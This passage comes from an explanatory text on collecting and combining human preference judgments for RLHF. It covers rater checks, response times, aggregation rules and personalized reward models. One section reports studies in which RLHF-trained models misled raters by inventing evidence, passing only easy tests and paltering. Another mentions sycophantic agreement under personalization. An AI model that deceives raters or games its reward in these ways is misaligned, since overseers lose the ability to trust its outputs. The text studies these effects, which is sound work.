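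In static annotation, raters see what real users ask, and several people can judge the same reply. Interactive annotation lets raters look for failures. A rater who gets the right refund limit can ask whether it still applies once the box is open, or insist on having read "30 days" somewhere to see whether the model changes its answer. Meta's annotators mildly challenged the characters in this way to see whether they stayed in role. They tagged replies that broke the character's description and wrote a better reply if both candidates failed. The rate of such violations, as judged by an AI model, fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over seven versions, though other parts of the training also changed.

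When annotators compare two models in a live conversation, if the preferred reply is always the one kept, the weaker model has to continue from replies written mostly by the better one. Nie and colleagues therefore kept one of the two replies at random, regardless of which one the annotator preferred.

Raters can also judge answers to their own questions. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on facts about the person. When the model had ordinary instructions, people preferred the personal answer 38.7% of the time and the impersonal one 41.9%. An AI judge given the same facts predicted their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, while a small model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%. No outside people rated the answers, but the results suggest that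 the person who asked is hard to replace as a judge of how personal an answer should be. This doesn't hold for questions of fact, because the person who asked may already believe a wrong answer.

### Time to check the answer

In 2024 an experiment seemed to show that training exploits raters who lack the time to check an answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge outputs from before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks:

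- In the reading task, 35 people had 3 minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was right, with the model arguing for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read.
- In the programming task, 10 students had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write tests and run them.

The trained models were hardly more accurate than before, but people accepted more of their mistakes. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people marked as correct, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in the reading task and from 29.6% to 47.9% in the programming task. People put in no less effort, using the full 3 minutes for both versions of the reading model and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model invented evidence that people found more convincing. The trained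 programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests people tried. Its reward had depended on passing only the two easiest tests for each problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code behind these results and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one of the three training setups, reran it and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but the rises of 24.1 and 18.3 points are not a sound estimate of the effect.

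Those bugs should have less effect on the error rates before reinforcement learning, which were already high. People misjudged 31% of the programs and 41% to 43% of the reading answers, where guessing would give 50%. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits, so their experiment can't show how much an extra ten minutes would have helped.

Newer evidence supports a more modest claim, that RLHF can raise approval while lowering honesty. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating after RLHF, a clear increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the same training led to more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). This evidence matches the experiments with shopping advice, but it doesn't measure whether people got worse at spotting errors.

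Raters can also get help from another model. Wen and colleagues list four kinds: splitting a task into parts, generating test cases, writing critiques and staging debates between models. They add that most researchers had not tested such help on subtle, misleading errors, and name a 2022 paper on critiques by Saunders and colleagues as the exception. If a critique suggests comparing the limit with the policy page, the rater can check it quickly instead of searching for the error. But a wrong critique can lead the rater to abandon a correct judgment, and even strong models write some flawed ones. The shop could measure the effect by planting known errors in some answers, showing critiques to half of its raters, and comparing how many errors each group misses and how many correct answers it rejects.

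### What the time taken reveals

Rating tools can record, at no extra cost, how long each choice takes. In psychology experiments, people tend to choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when the two are close. The drift-diffusion model explains this as a build-up of noisy evidence. The evidence drifts toward the better option at a speed equal to the difference in reward, $r$, and the person chooses once it reaches a threshold, $+a$ for one option or $-a$ for the other. A large difference moves the evidence to the threshold quickly. If there is no difference, only noise moves the evidence, so it takes longer to reach a threshold.

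Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version of the model. The probability of choosing the better option and the average time $T$ are

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ar}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}$$

With $a = 1/2$, the first formula is the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows the formulas' predictions for this value of $a$, assuming people take 20 seconds on average to decide between equally good answers, excluding reading time.

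| Difference in reward | Choose the better answer | Average time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20.0 s |
| 1.1 | 75% | 18.2 s |
| 3 | 95% | 12.1 s |
| 6 | 99.8% | 6.6 s |
| 8 | 99.97% | 5.0 s |

In the last two rows, nearly everyone makes the same choice, so a developer would need thousands of comparisons to distinguish the two differences using choices alone. The times still differ by about a quarter.

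Choices and times combine into a simple rule. Let $Y$ be $+1$ when the rater picks the first answer and $-1$ when the rater picks the second. Then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} = \frac{r}{a}$$

so the average choice divided by the average time is proportional to the difference in reward. For a difference of 3, the average choice is 0.905 and the ratio is 0.905/12.1, or about 0.075. For a difference of 6 it is 0.995/6.6, or about 0.15, which is twice as much.

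Usually each pair gets only one judgment, so there is no average time to divide by. Sawarni and colleagues first fit two rough models, one that predicts the time $\hat t$ and one that predicts the difference in reward $\hat r_0$. They then fit the final $r$ by minimizing the average of

$$\big(Y - (T-\hat t)\,\hat r_0 - r\,\hat t\,\big)^2$$

The middle term uses the rater's actual response time to cancel most of any error in the predicted time, which would otherwise pass straight into $r$. For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, the paper proves that the uncertainty of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the uncertainty of an estimate that also uses response times grows much more slowly. The method also outperformed using choices alone in experiments on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, including a task with images.

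Results on real text have been less encouraging. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) assume only that a rater's quicker choices tend to reflect that rater's stronger preferences. Their method ranks each rater's comparisons by response time and trains the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the choice was quicker. With simulated times, it needed 61% to 83% of the data to match an ordinary reward model. On MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, response times were not a useful signal. They suggest this is likely because the workers also had to state how strong each preference was, judge separate categories and justify their choice, so the recorded times included much more than the decision.

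MultiPref includes two other signs of a strong preference. Using agreement among the four people who judged each comparison raised the reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 points. Using the raters' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could be chance.

Even with a simpler form, response times may be a poor measure of how certain raters are about judgments of fact. A rater who opens the policy page, finds the limit and returns to the two answers has spent a minute on the choice but is now certain of it. Another who likes the friendlier answer may click within five seconds. Response times are still worth recording because they help identify raters who answer too quickly to have read the text.

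### Asking the same person twice

People can change their judgments without learning anything new. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten of the participants judged 75 pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs, or 68%. The other 32% may include switches to "about the same" as well as reversals. Agreement was 73.9% where they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, but with so few pairs, that difference could be due to chance.

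Inconsistency of this kind limits a reward model's measured accuracy. Suppose a person chooses answer A over answer B with probability $p$ each time they compare the two. Two independent judgments then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 68% if $p$ is 0.8. Even a model that always predicted A would match a single judgment only 80% of the time, so an accuracy of 75% on data like these is close to the best possible.

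Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some judgments express no preference. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. In a well-known 1964 study, many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave answers that were close to random. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for something similar in PRISM and found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored a plain greeting and offer of help 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

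Of the 44 cases, 25 were classed as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences the person had constructed on the spot. One rater scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Four more cases looked like mistakes, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the prompt. Just one was counted as a real preference that hadn't settled. Wording also affected ratings. In the PluriHarms dataset, one person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and an equivalent request in other words 0.

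The 44 cases are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. The classification is also partly circular, because a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about, so any large change in its score counts as a non-attitude. A more useful figure comes from 683 pairs of nearly identical items in PRISM, each pair scored by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of the pairs.

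Random answers can average out. If raters choose between two greetings by tossing a coin, the Bradley-Terry model correctly scores the greetings as equally good, and the developer has only wasted some money. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a choice someone makes 75% of the time can be a real, weak preference. Their main objection is that inconsistency isn't always symmetric. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so including them lowers the overall average as well as adding noise. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't shown that leaving these raters out produces a better reward model, and consistent raters aren't necessarily right.

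It makes sense not to pay for judgments on greetings, and to let raters say they have no preference. But raters can also use a tie option to avoid hard choices. In the painting study, the experts who chose it most often were less likely to agree with the others.

### Checking the raters

Developers can build several checks into the work itself. They detect different problems, so passing one says little about the others.

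| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction among the tasks, such as "choose the first answer" | People who don't read | People who skim, or who recognize the test |
| A question with a known answer | Guessing and careless reading | Bias where no answer is clearly right |
| The same item again later | Random or unsettled answers | A mistake the rater makes every time |
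| The same pair with the order swapped | A habit of picking the first answer | A habit of picking the longer answer |
| The same content in other words | Judgments that depend on phrasing | Misunderstood criteria |
| All three pairings of three outputs | Choices that contradict each other | A consistent but wrong rule |

None of these would reveal that one rater reads "helpful" as "informative" while another reads it as "kind", because each can apply their own reading consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or testing whether groups of raters respond differently to the same items.

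Questions with known answers, or golden questions, are probably the most useful check on raters. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that golden questions need clear answers and must look like the rest of the work. They take as candidates the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most certain, and suggest that experts remove the doubtful ones. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons on which it was most certain.

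One study tested golden questions on 90 online workers and compared them with plain instructions to choose a particular answer. Workers who got every check right were more accurate on the remaining comparisons than workers who missed one, and the gap was larger for the golden questions. A worker can easily spot an instruction, follow it, and go back to clicking at random.

Choosing the golden questions with a reward model favors raters who already agree with that model. If the model overrates long answers, many of the questions it chooses will wrongly favor them too, and a careful rater who prefers short answers may fail. The shop can avoid this by writing its own questions. For example, it can pair an answer that gives the 14-day limit with one that gives the 30-day limit. The pair looks like any other comparison, and the policy page shows which answer is correct.

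A handful of golden questions is too few to reliably separate careful raters from careless ones. Suppose a careful rater gets 95% of them right, and a careless one gets 75% by reading half of the pairs and guessing the rest. With 10 questions and a pass mark of 9, 91% of careful raters pass, but so do 24% of careless ones. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 35, 99% of careful raters and 4% of careless ones pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of questions, up to about a hundred, partly because raters can learn to recognize a small set.

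If a bonus depends on the result, raters who know the pass mark can reduce their effort until they expect to score only just above it. This makes the test less decisive than the calculation above suggests. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that, when raters adapt in this way, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for $n$ golden questions. If raters put in the same effort regardless, it would shrink exponentially.

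Repeated items need some distance between them, or raters will remember their earlier answers. Zhao and colleagues repeated 30 pairs for each expert, with at least ten others in between, and the experts gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time. They also looked for circular choices, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These made up between 0.1% and 4.5% of the sets of three, compared with about 25% if choices were random. The 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came after three days, from ordinary users judging a matter of taste, so a developer shouldn't require the same consistency from both groups.

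Failing a check is a better reason to remove a rater's work than disagreeing with the majority. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behavior. Zhao and colleagues also flagged the experts whose rankings were furthest from the group's, but kept all of them after reviewing their work.

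## Combining the judgments of several raters

Suppose three raters compare two answers to a customer's question, and two of them prefer the first. The developers need a rule for combining these votes into one training signal, a step known as aggregation. The right rule depends on why the third rater disagreed. If the third rater never opened the refund policy page, the vote is an error and the other two should outweigh it. If the question could be about refunds or about repairs under warranty, both choices may be sensible. If the raters differ over whether an answer should be brief or friendly, checking the facts will not show that either side is wrong.

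### Why raters disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data (such as ambiguous text), the task (such as unclear instructions) and the raters (their mistakes, tastes and backgrounds). Some of this disagreement is random, and some follows a pattern a model can learn. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing the instructions when disagreement comes from inattention or confusion, but recording the disagreement when a task draws on personal beliefs.

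Outright error seems to explain only a minority of disagreements between raters. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found clear disagreement in 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, another dataset with several raters per comparison. They read samples of these cases and noted the likely causes, sometimes several per case, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

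| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Two valid readings of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Whether an answer is safe | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers inferred these causes without asking the raters. A rater who overlooked a mistake in the longer answer could easily look like one who prefers long answers.

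Raters can help settle this by marking the words that decided their choice. In HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, three people labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and could highlight their evidence. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked at posts on which the raters split between hate speech and offensive. In 58% of the pairs of raters who chose different labels, more than half of the words that either rater highlighted were highlighted by both. These raters had evidently relied on much of the same evidence but disagreed about whether it was hate speech or merely offensive. The shop could use the same check. A rater who prefers the 30-day answer and marks its refund limit has made a mistake, whereas one who marks the greeting is probably expressing a taste.

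When a question is ambiguous, it is often better to improve the answer than to take a vote among raters. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia in its wider form dates from 1963. A vote would reward one year and penalize the other, but a good answer would explain both.

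### Outvoting mistakes

If raters are usually right and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is more accurate than a single rater. When each rater is right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%. Voting is less accurate than a single rater when most raters share a misconception. If a confident tone leads 60% of raters to accept a false claim, the majority of three will accept it 65% of the time.

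A majority vote also counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene published the standard remedy in 1979, and Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference data. For each rater $j$ it estimates a table of probabilities $C^{(j)}_{tk}$, the chance that the rater gives label $k$ when the true label is $t$. The labels are "first answer better", "tie" and "second answer better". The method needs no answer key:

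1. Start with provisional answers, usually from a majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional answers to estimate that rater's table.
3. Use the tables to work out how probable each true label is for each comparison $i$:

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{p_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} p_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they settle.

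Here $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave, and $p_t$ is how common label $t$ is overall. Suppose one rater, who is right 95% of the time, prefers the 14-day answer, while two others, each right 60% of the time, prefer the 30-day answer. If we ignore ties and assume that both answers were equally likely to be better before we saw the labels, the odds in favor of the 14-day answer are $(0.95/0.05) \times (0.4/0.6)^2 \approx 8.4$, a probability of 89%, although a majority vote would choose the 30-day answer. The tables also account for raters' habits, so if a rater calls nearly everything a tie, their ties provide little information but their clear preferences provide a lot.

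Huang and colleagues then give contested comparisons less weight in training. They measure how evenly the directional votes split, counting reliable raters more. With their standard setting, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and a two-to-one split among equally reliable raters gets 0.54. They also drop comparisons that their method classifies as ties. In MultiPref, these make up 29% of comparisons, compared with 12% under simple averaging.

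With DPO on MultiPref, the method raised a Llama model's win rate on Arena Hard from 43.7% to 46.6%. The rate was 42.5% without the reliability estimates and 45.4% without the weighting, so most of the gain came from estimating reliability. A Qwen model's rate on the same benchmark fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The method also helped in most tests on HelpSteer2, but that dataset doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues treated each label's position in the record as if it identified a rater, so those results are weak evidence about individual reliability.

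Dawid and Skene's method assumes that there is a true label and that raters make mistakes independently. If two of three raters rely on the same outdated help page, the method may underestimate the reliability of the third, who read the current one. On questions of taste, a rater with unusual taste will look unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting raters partly by how consistent their own judgments are, which doesn't penalize someone for consistently disagreeing with everyone else.

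Most comparisons have only one rater, so there are no other votes to check the label against. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) checks it against the model being trained. The method adjusts only the labels that contradict the model and leaves the rest at full weight. When the researchers reversed 10% to 30% of the labels, judges preferred the resulting model to one trained by ordinary DPO on the correct labels. The reversed labels were all errors, but in real data a label that contradicts the model may come from a careful rater who has caught a mistake or holds a minority view.

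### Three raters per comparison, or one?

Nie and colleagues tested whether extra raters improve a reward model. Three annotators independently judged which of two replies from Meta's character chats was more engaging. The researchers trained pointwise models, which score each reply separately, and pairwise models, which read both together. They used three versions of the training data: only the comparisons with unanimous labels, one randomly chosen label per comparison, or all the labels, including contradictory ones. They tested each model on both single random labels and unanimous ones.

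| Training labels | Pointwise, random test labels | Pointwise, agreed test items | Pairwise, random test labels | Pairwise, agreed test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

The choice of training labels made almost no difference. Training on one random label per comparison worked as well as training on all three, with a third of the ratings. Random mistakes average out over many comparisons.

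The choice of test labels mattered much more. Training improved the pointwise model by about four percentage points on items the raters agreed on, but the same model appeared to have learned almost nothing when tested against randomly drawn labels. This is partly because, when raters split two to one, even a model that always predicts the majority label matches a randomly drawn one only two-thirds of the time.

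A team with a budget for 6,000 ratings should therefore spend most of them on different comparisons, with one rater each, and keep a few hundred comparisons with three or more raters for testing. Nie and colleagues caution that engagement is subjective and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. A test set made up only of comparisons on which raters agreed leaves out every case in which they hold different values, so it can't show how the reward model treats a minority.

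### Pooling preferences is a vote

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on day 20, and the model has three correct ways to say no. Answer A is one line, B adds a sentence of explanation, and C quotes the policy at length. Of the raters, 60% rank them A, B, C. The other 40% want a reason but prefer a short one, so they rank them B, C, A.

In direct votes, A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, and everyone prefers B to C. A's average win rate is therefore 0.6, B's is $(0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7$, and C's is $(0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2$. A Bradley-Terry model fitted with equal weight on all three pairs also ranks B first, with scores of 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. It predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A.

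Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why. If every answer can have its own score $r$, the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one:

$$\text{average win rate of } y = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

where $z$ is a randomly drawn competing answer. The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so the answer with the highest average win rate must get the highest score. Ranking candidates by average win rate is the Borda count, an election method from the 18th century. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves the result for RLHF when raters differ in ways the training data doesn't record.

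This loss follows the majority when it is applied to a single pair, but behaves like the Borda count when several options share a scale. For a single pair, if a share $\eta$ of raters prefers A, the best gap between the scores is $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, which always favors the majority's choice. With 60% for A, the gap is 0.41 in A's favor. Once A and B also have to share a scale with C, the gap becomes 0.31 in B's favor. Two papers with overlapping authorship seem to contradict each other about the loss because their descriptions apply to different cases. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) compares it to the Borda count, while *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) uses it as the example of majority aggregation and also draws this distinction.

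The outcome changes again if the developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. The reward model is then trained only on the results that A beat B, A beat C and B beat C, so it ranks A first. According to Halpern and colleagues, this amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by the number of head-to-head contests they win.

| What the developers train on | Resulting order |
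|---|---|
| Only the votes between A and B | A, B |
| Every rater's vote on all three pairs | B, A, C |
| The majority's choice on each of the three pairs | A, B, C |

A majority vote can thus look like a way of cleaning the data and still change which answer wins.

Both winners are defensible. B is every rater's first or second choice, whereas A comes last for 40% of them. The Borda count favors such compromises, and its critics object that it rewards bland answers over ones that some people love and others dislike. Training can also greatly amplify a narrow win. If the policy starts equally likely to give A or B and the KL penalty is light ($\beta = 0.1$), it ends up giving B about 20 times as often as A.

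Another drawback of the Borda count is that the result depends on which answers the developers happened to sample. Without C, A would have won. A would also have won if the model had written four nearly identical versions of B. Each version would have won 58% of its comparisons on average, because the copies would have split the votes when compared with one another, while A would have won 60%. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but the developers must first decide how to measure similarity.

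Real reward models also can't set each answer's score independently, because they compute all scores with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can therefore score an answer below one that every rater liked less, which violates a basic guarantee of elections. The proof uses specially constructed cases and doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

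No method of counting votes can recover how much people care if the votes don't record it. A 60-to-40 vote looks the same whether the minority is mildly disappointed or can't use the answer at all. An even split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two camps have strong opposite views. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart, but one is not. Developers should therefore collect more than one vote from each rater and record who cast each vote.

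### How the choice of raters and rules changed trained models

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on these choices, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five responses to gender-related prompts and scored them from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The responses came from a model without safety filters. Most of the 1,761 responses had about three raters, and for 85% of the responses the ratings differed by at least a point.

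On average, men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, Black participants gave ratings 44% higher than White participants did, and conservatives gave ratings about 27% higher than liberals did. Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of data from each group, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

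- Training on women's ratings gave a toxicity score 0.035 lower than training on men's.
- Training on liberals' ratings gave an emotional awareness score 0.049 higher than training on conservatives'.
- Training on White participants' ratings gave an emotional awareness score 0.046 higher than training on Black participants'.

These differences are statistically significant but much smaller than the effects of the aggregation rule. Agreement about toxicity within each group was also low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so a model of "what women think" would misrepresent many women.

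In two further experiments, Ali and colleagues used everyone's toxicity ratings and varied how they processed them. The figures show how far each version lowered the toxicity score compared with no training.

| What the training used | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, 5-point scale | 0.242 |
| All ratings, reduced to 3 points | 0.225 |
| All ratings, reduced to yes or no | 0.198 |
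| Average rating per response | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | 0.039 |

The paper concludes that disagreement contains a useful signal, but the methods it compared also produced different amounts of training data. Keeping all ratings gives about three times as many training examples as keeping one per response, and requiring full agreement discards most responses. The fairest comparison is between the average and the majority, because both leave at most one label per response. The average did clearly better, perhaps because it turns a 1, a 4 and a 5 into a 3 instead of ignoring the 1. The result on scales is also limited, because all raters used five points and the researchers merged the categories afterwards, dropping neutral ratings from the yes-or-no version. They didn't test how people rate when given only two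 options.

Requiring full agreement gave the worst results here, although it had worked as well as any other method at Meta. Nie and colleagues tested how well a reward model predicts agreed choices, while Ali and colleagues tested how a finished policy behaves. Ali and colleagues also relied on a single AI model to rate toxicity. Their experiment therefore shows that keeping disagreement made models less toxic by that measure, but not that the dissenting raters were happier with the outcome.

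Keeping all the votes doesn't by itself teach a reward model where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined scores from HelpSteer2. On average, it scored the two answers in a pair 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.22 points apart when they didn't. Such a model pushes the policy toward one side of a dispute nearly as strongly as toward an answer that everyone prefers. Training on individual votes instead of combined scores didn't solve the problem.

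### Protecting the worst-off group

Instead of pooling everyone's votes, developers can train a separate reward model $r_g$ for each group $g$ and choose the policy that does best for the group it serves worst:

$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x, y)\big]$$

Chua and colleagues name MaxMin-RLHF as a method of this type. Suppose 90% of the shop's customers would give a plain answer 10 points and a detailed one 6, while the other 10% would give the plain answer 2 and the detailed one 7. The plain answer has the higher average, 9.2 against 6.1. But its lowest group score is 2, compared with 6 for the detailed answer, so this rule chooses the detailed one.

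This protection lowers the majority's scores, by 4 points each in the example. The developers also have to decide which groups count and compare points across groups, although choices between answers don't reveal whether one group's 2 is worse than another's 6. The smallest group usually has the fewest raters, so the least reliable reward model may determine the outcome for everyone. A softer rule maximizes the product of the groups' scores, which favors balanced scores without letting one group decide the outcome.

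### Keeping the range of answers

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three goals for a model that serves people who disagree. An Overton model presents the range of reasonable answers, a steerable model adopts the perspective a user asks for, and a distributional model gives different answers in proportion to how many people hold them. The paper adds that developers should state whose judgments they are trying to match, such as those of a whole population, one country or a subgroup.

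Matching proportions helps minorities less than it seems to. Suppose 60% of customers prefer answer A and the rest prefer B. If the shop gives A to a random 60% of customers and B to the rest, a customer gets their first choice with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. Always giving A would satisfy 60%. Random variation makes more sense in creative work, where the same person asks many times and benefits from variety. Factual answers shouldn't vary this way, because if 20% of raters believed in the 30-day limit, one customer in five would be told about it.

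Randomizing can be useful when majority preferences form a cycle. If three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so no answer beats all the others. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average, which here means giving each answer a third of the time. This method doesn't protect minorities in general, though. In the earlier example, it would always give A because A wins every direct vote.

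Showing several answers side by side avoids leaving the choice of answer to chance, but it makes replies longer and requires the reader to choose. It works best when people accept more than one answer. Chua and colleagues asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge three answers to each of 107 questions on local topics. Three people judged each question, and they could accept any number of answers. For 79% of the questions, two or more people accepted each of at least two answers. This is weaker evidence of hidden agreement than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have given the same result for about 80% of the questions. The study does show that asking people to pick a single best answer hides how many others they would accept.

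A reward model can also predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on all the individual ratings. It was better than standard reward models at distinguishing comparisons that raters disagreed on from those they agreed on, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers can use a wide spread as a sign that the AI should ask what the customer wants or that a person should review the case.

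Results on HateXplain are less encouraging. Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers, rather than reward models for RLHF: one on majority labels, one on the proportions of votes, and one with a separate output for each of 106 raters. All three classified 80% to 83% of posts correctly when raters had agreed, but only 55% to 58% when they had not. The test counted the majority's label as correct, which no model can predict reliably when raters are split. The version with separate outputs was the least accurate on contested posts, but it was much less confident in its errors, at 0.50 compared with 0.71 for the majority version.

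### Personal reward models

The finest division is one reward model per person. A full model for everyone would need far too much data, so most methods learn a few shared components $r_k$ and estimate only how much each person $u$ cares about them:

$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, r_k(x, y)$$

If the components were brevity and detail, a few choices by a customer could be enough to estimate their two weights. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes other ways to personalize a model, such as adding a small set of parameters for each user or putting a summary of the user's preferences in the prompt. It cites gains of 15% to 30% over models without personalization on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized tasks.

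Gârbacea argues that personalization helps people with unusual preferences without disadvantaging the majority. That holds for the length of an answer but is harder to defend for its content. A model that learns what a person likes to hear can also learn which false beliefs that person enjoys having confirmed, and research has already shown that placing user profiles in the prompt increases inappropriate agreement. Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of filter bubbles, entrenched values and manipulation, and proposes keeping the same safety limits for everyone. Personal models also require storing information about each user, and this information is missing for new users.

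### The case for one shared standard

Some answers shouldn't depend on who is asking. Two customers who bought the same kettle on the same day are entitled to the same refund, and a model that told one of them the refund period was 30 days because that customer prefers good news would be both wrong and unfair. Outsiders can also test a model against a shared standard. If every user has a different reward model, nobody can check them all, and a developer can explain away any bad answer as that user's preference.

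The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the criticism that one pooled reward misrepresents people who disagree. But it argues that a set of non-negotiable objectives should come first, and admits that this rules out many preferences people actually have. It also argues that adding up votes can't justify a standard, because raters may share prejudices.

The main objection is that someone has to write the standard, and so far small groups of developers have mostly done it. Gârbacea points out that a few thousand raters, mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, shape models that billions of people use. A standard based on these raters' habits can look neutral to the people who wrote it. Ali and colleagues want experts to support public participation, not replace it, and call for regular checks of which groups dominate the data.

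The two sides agree more than they seem to, since Gârbacea also wants common safety limits and the position paper notes that the leading pluralist proposals include constraints. They differ mainly over how much the common rules should cover. For the shop, the refund limit should be a common rule, because the policy page states it and a rater who disagrees is mistaken. The length and tone of the answer can vary, preferably according to what the customer asks for. Safety is harder because raters don't agree on where the common limits should be. In MultiPref, 16% of the disagreements involved whether an answer was safe. Developers could settle these disagreements by counting votes, but they would still be choosing the raters and the counting rule, and they should disclose both choices.

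## Collecting new feedback as the model changes

People vote on answers that an earlier version of the model wrote, so their votes become less useful as training changes the model, whatever rule the developers use to combine the votes.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) normally collected comparisons of new clips throughout training, but in one test they collected them all at the beginning. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent in this test sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on endlessly. Human error can't explain the result, because a program that knew the game's score made the comparisons instead of human raters. Those comparisons only covered the way an unskilled agent plays.

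### Why correct judgments go out of date

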